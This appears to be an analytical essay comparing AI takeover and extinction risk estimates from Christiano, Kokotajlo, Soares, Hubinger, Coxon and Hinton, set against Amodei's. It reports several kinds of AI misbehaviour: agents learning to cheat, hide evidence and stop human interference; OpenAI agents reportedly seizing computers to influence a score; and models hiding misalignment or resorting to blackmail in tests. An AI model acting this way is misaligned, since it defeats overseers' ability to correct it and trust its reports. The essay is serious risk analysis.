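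thezvi doubts that the recruits' reasons are reliable evidence, since people who want a job at Anthropic have an incentive to praise what it values. He also thinks the standards at the top are still far too low. On his view, Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and gaining ground in the first doesn't make up for speeding up the second.

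Amodei says a leading company has more power to get other companies to raise their standards. If Anthropic delays in order to influence them, each month of delay could reduce that influence. But he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could lose its lead for a while and still have some influence, and the case for staying in front is weaker than his strategy suggests.

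His other defence is that going too slowly would put AI in the hands of worse people. As the example above shows, this is a serious objection to a long pause by the careful laboratories alone, but it is much weaker against a delay shorter than their lead or a slowdown that covers everyone. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does, and would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's remark that AI also has great benefits suggests that he might not support one.

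Every laboratory can also make this objection. Anthropic can call OpenAI less careful, OpenAI can say the same of Meta, and all of them can point to China. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, notes that Amodei is asking to set the pace while running the company that is winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that people should stop entrusting him with so much power. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable.

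## Why do others who expect AGI as soon give higher figures?

Some people expect AGI about as soon as Amodei does but fear it considerably more. They must therefore disagree with him about how carefully people will develop AI, or about how much that care will help. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, come closest to sharing his dates. Others have described the danger without saying when they expect AGI. We can't infer a general pattern from a few people chosen for their prominence, but we can still weigh their reasons.

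### Christiano's figures

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2016 he and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He also sits on the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of the company's models. He says he owns no OpenAI shares.

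For years Paul Christiano was the leading optimist among people who worried about AI. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) remembers him arguing that researchers had a reasonable chance of aligning AI built by ordinary methods, while Yudkowsky argued that alignment was much harder. Christiano's timelines were also fairly long. In *Paul Christiano* (2023), Patel summarised them as a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

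Christiano's timelines are much shorter now. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. If the chance were the same in the second year, his figure for two years would be about 56%. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses" in one or two years, so an earlier arrival date can't explain why Christiano sounds more alarmed.

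Christiano has given several easily confused risk figures since September. In his statement on joining the board, he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He estimated there that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

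He told Patel the same month that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This may not be an increase from his September figure of 4%, which is slightly closer to 10% than to 1% in proportional terms (10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1). But he also said his timelines had shortened considerably because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled in pace, so his estimate of the risk may well have risen too.

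The most widely quoted figure covers more than permanent loss of control. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) reports that Christiano saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misalignment would stop people from living normally, whether because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage. If one in five of those cases ended in permanent loss of control, the 20% would include a 4% risk of it, the same as his September estimate for one year.

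Christiano's definition of a takeover is also broader than extinction. In a takeover, AI systems would be in charge as people are today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover would still count if everybody survived. His figure excludes disasters that people deliberately cause with AI they control, which Amodei's 25% includes.

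### Why Christiano expects trouble

His argument begins with AI taking over AI research, which he thinks could be fully automated in several months or several years. After that, better methods would produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems would find still better methods. He calls the evidence "very uncertain" but thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in methods than developers have made since they invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago.

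Developers would then have little time to learn from one system before they had to control a far more capable one. Amodei expects self-improvement to be continuous, but Christiano's worry would still apply if a decade of progress took only a few months.

The second part of the argument is that training rewards high scores, and an agent that learns to want them may also learn to cheat, hide the evidence and stop people from interfering. Developers can penalise cheating, but Christiano argues that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take complete control and a view of people as obstacles to overcome.

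The comparison is useful because OpenAI's agents did take control of computers to influence a score, but it is weaker as a prediction of how far such behaviour would go. thezvi, who largely agrees with Christiano, points out that a much more capable agent might get its reward and stop there, or refuse to try because of the consequences. People might also notice in time to undo the damage. He suspects that many people would reject Christiano's claim that a similar incident could escalate until humanity could not recover. Someone who rejects that claim could accept most of Christiano's account of training and still give a much lower estimate.

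Christiano supports experiments on alignment but is less confident than Anthropic about what they will achieve. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method he helped create, to "probably break down at some point". He also doubts its possible replacements. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded and leads, is developing a backup in case current methods fail, and he puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

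Other researchers propose using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, or reading models' chains of thought for signs of trouble. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano says nobody has yet shown that these methods can control advanced AI. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are evidence that a weaker model can help align a slightly stronger one, but they don't settle his doubt about whether it could help align a much stronger one.

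He also worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful model and then held it back, someone might steal the model or the methods used to make it. A less careful developer could then continue the work, leaving the laboratory much less freedom to wait. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, while they strengthen their security and learn to recognise danger, so that they can stop later when stopping matters most.

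### The same reasoning as Amodei's

Christiano, like Amodei, says that the danger depends on what people do. His estimate of roughly even odds of catastrophe applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route, and he hopes the probability will be much lower because they won't. He thinks laboratories can make a large difference by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and agreeing on safety standards. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore about the probabilities in Amodei's division of the future into safer and more dangerous paths.

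Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Christiano says that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with "realistic policy responses". Christiano also wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is therefore more pessimistic than Amodei about both how well people will behave and how well they must behave to avoid a catastrophe.

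Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe on the dangerous path at 50%. The first thinks there is a 70% chance that the careful path is taken, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The second might reach a different overall estimate because they disagree about how likely care is, how effective it is, or both.

| Chance of the careful path | Risk on it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 18.5% |
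| 70% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 40% | 5% | 32% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since neither man has published a full set. They show that moderate disagreements about human conduct and the value of caution can more than double an estimate, even when people agree on the arrival date and the danger of racing.

Christiano's figures are reasonably consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year without a slowdown, and a takeover then has a 50% chance, the risk is about 17%. He told Patel that rushing ahead would make the one-year risk "significantly more than" 10%. The 17% figure assumes that the takeover would also happen within the year, so it is a rough check rather than an estimate he has given.

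Christiano's 15% over three years is lower than Amodei's broader, undated 25%, but his figures imply that the danger will grow. If the first year carries a 4% risk, the next two must carry about 6% each for the total to reach 15%. If the risk then stayed at 6% a year, it would add up to about 45% after ten years. Christiano hasn't made that forecast, and better alignment could lower the yearly risk. Still, ranking the two men by their headline percentages would probably put them in the wrong order.

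### Kokotajlo's slower route

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ended either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. In July 2026, he told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues.

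His team's alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until about 2040. Laboratories would publish their research, and several countries would reach similar capabilities. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newly built data centres, so nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. This would avoid the overhang that made Altman worry about a long delay.

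Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under this plan, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The plan involves a delay of more than a decade, while Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days between generations and would welcome an extra year or two overall. Kokotajlo's estimate for this much more cautious plan is within the 10–25% range Amodei once gave for the future as a whole.

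He thinks governments are unlikely to adopt Plan A, and his team gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. If loss of control had exactly a 50% chance in every other case, the overall risk would be about 43–48%. This range is only a rough guide to how much his estimate depends on cooperation, because some other slowdown might be safer than the race, and "total catastrophe" may not mean quite the same as loss of control.

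Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the science, and thinks people could probably solve alignment if they followed Plan A well. They would first need AIs that could do research as well as human experts and were honest enough to trust. A vast number of these AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might then finish the work in a few years. Leike similarly proposes using human-level AI to help align superintelligence, but Kokotajlo thinks the present race won't leave time for this.

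He thinks a few months is far too short because the work involves more than correcting visible mistakes. Developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design, and the safest training methods may also be slower. Worse, a capable but misaligned model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so a lab could complete several rounds of correction that appeared to work without discovering the problem.

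Kokotajlo thinks countries could enforce a slowdown. His team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare, and that equipment for checking them would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. If so, the main obstacle is political. He now suggests the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since he thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

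### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that careful development would make superintelligence reasonably safe. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares defines superintelligence as AI better than the best human at every mental task, and says the most likely outcome of anyone building it is "literally everybody on the planet dying". His claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it includes no date or precise percentage. He and Yudkowsky think the most important choice is whether anyone builds it at all.

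Soares bases this partly on developers not writing a model's behaviour line by line. A programmer can usually trace and fix a fault in ordinary software, but when a model threatens someone, its developers can't find and delete the instruction responsible.

Anthropic's researchers greatly reduced blackmail in tests without finding a faulty line of code, which weakens this argument as a claim about present models. But a correction made without fully understanding the cause may not work on a very different model. This matters more if, as they argue, alignment must succeed on the first attempt with a system able to escape correction. Unlike Christiano, they see little chance that ordinary caution would make that attempt safe.

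### Warnings from inside Anthropic

Some people who doubt the labs' plans still work there. Hubinger leads alignment science work at Anthropic, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it was "not clearly on track" to find one.

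His figure could fit inside Amodei's broader 25%, so his bigger disagreement is with the confidence outsiders might draw from Anthropic's research. He supports experiments but says the company has no plan for the systems that make extinction most plausible.

His comments followed the resignation of his colleague Coxon on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

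Coxon gave no probability or arrival date in that statement. He criticized the premise that laboratories can control the pace. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by six weeks is some evidence against his criticism, but it doesn't show that the company would accept a much longer delay or let a competitor overtake it.

He also claimed that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. If executives express this fear in private, their public statements may make them sound calmer than they are. Outsiders can't check private conversations, and "could" might describe a chance of 1% or 50%. But many employees have expressed fear openly. Hubinger did so the day after Coxon resigned, and CBS News reports that more than 1,300 AI company staff signed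 a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

None of this establishes what Altman, Amodei or Hassabis says in private. Amodei has publicly given a 25% chance of a terrible outcome, so that figure would be misleading only if his private estimate were higher. Altman's "very low" leaves more room for a gap between his public and private estimates. Holding a responsible position can also affect how people express themselves. One commenter on the *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* thought Christiano had softened his tone because he was becoming a director, though another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

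### A moderate figure from outside the laboratories

Hinton warns about AI constantly but gives a range close to Amodei's. He puts the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). The period he gives varies. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises an interview in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, while Antena 3 reports that he considers 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction within a decade.

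Hinton used to say that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In November 2026 he said that Christiano's lectures had led him to think about the next 18 months instead, which he found "terrifying". He gave his 10–20% estimate before that change, so we can't tell how much a shorter timeline would raise it.

His range shows that someone can reach a moderate figure without running an AI company, but not that the figure is well founded. Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called a 10% estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Christiano largely concedes this about his own numbers, which he says can't be calculated from any model or set of similar past events. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to justify a very low number, so Huang's objection doesn't support one.

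### The estimates side by side

The table gives the premise that each person most clearly rejects or doubts. "Not stated" means that the cited statements don't supply the information.

| Person | Arrival forecast | Figure | Event and period | Premise in dispute, in their words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, overall | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown | 15% | Irreversible loss of control within three years | Stepwise correction: governance is "probably not mature enough to notice" trouble |
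| Christiano, fastest route | As above | About 50% | AI takeover; period not stated | Control of pace: slowing down would be "very costly and painful" |
| Kokotajlo, present race | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 (median) | More than 50% | Loss of control; period not stated | Experimental alignment: "we are not going to solve these problems in time" |
| Kokotajlo, Plan A | Superintelligence delayed until about 2040 | About 15% | Total catastrophe; period not stated | Stepwise correction: some failures become obvious only "after it's too late" |
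| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not stated | "The most likely outcome" | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence; period not stated | Experimental alignment: "we can't figure out exactly why" AI misbehaves (Soares) |
| Hubinger | Not stated | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Experimental alignment: "not clearly on track" for superintelligence |
| Coxon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Control of pace: Anthropic is "locked in a race" |
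| Hinton | Within ten years; now considering 18 months | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity; period varies | Not stated |

Only three estimates are clearly higher than Amodei's 25%, and all are conditional: Kokotajlo's is for the present race, Christiano's is for the fastest route, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is for superintelligence. Christiano and Kokotajlo think a slower and more careful approach could remove much of the danger. Their figures are higher largely because they think AI needs much more time than the laboratories have so far been willing to give it, and they expect people to take too little.
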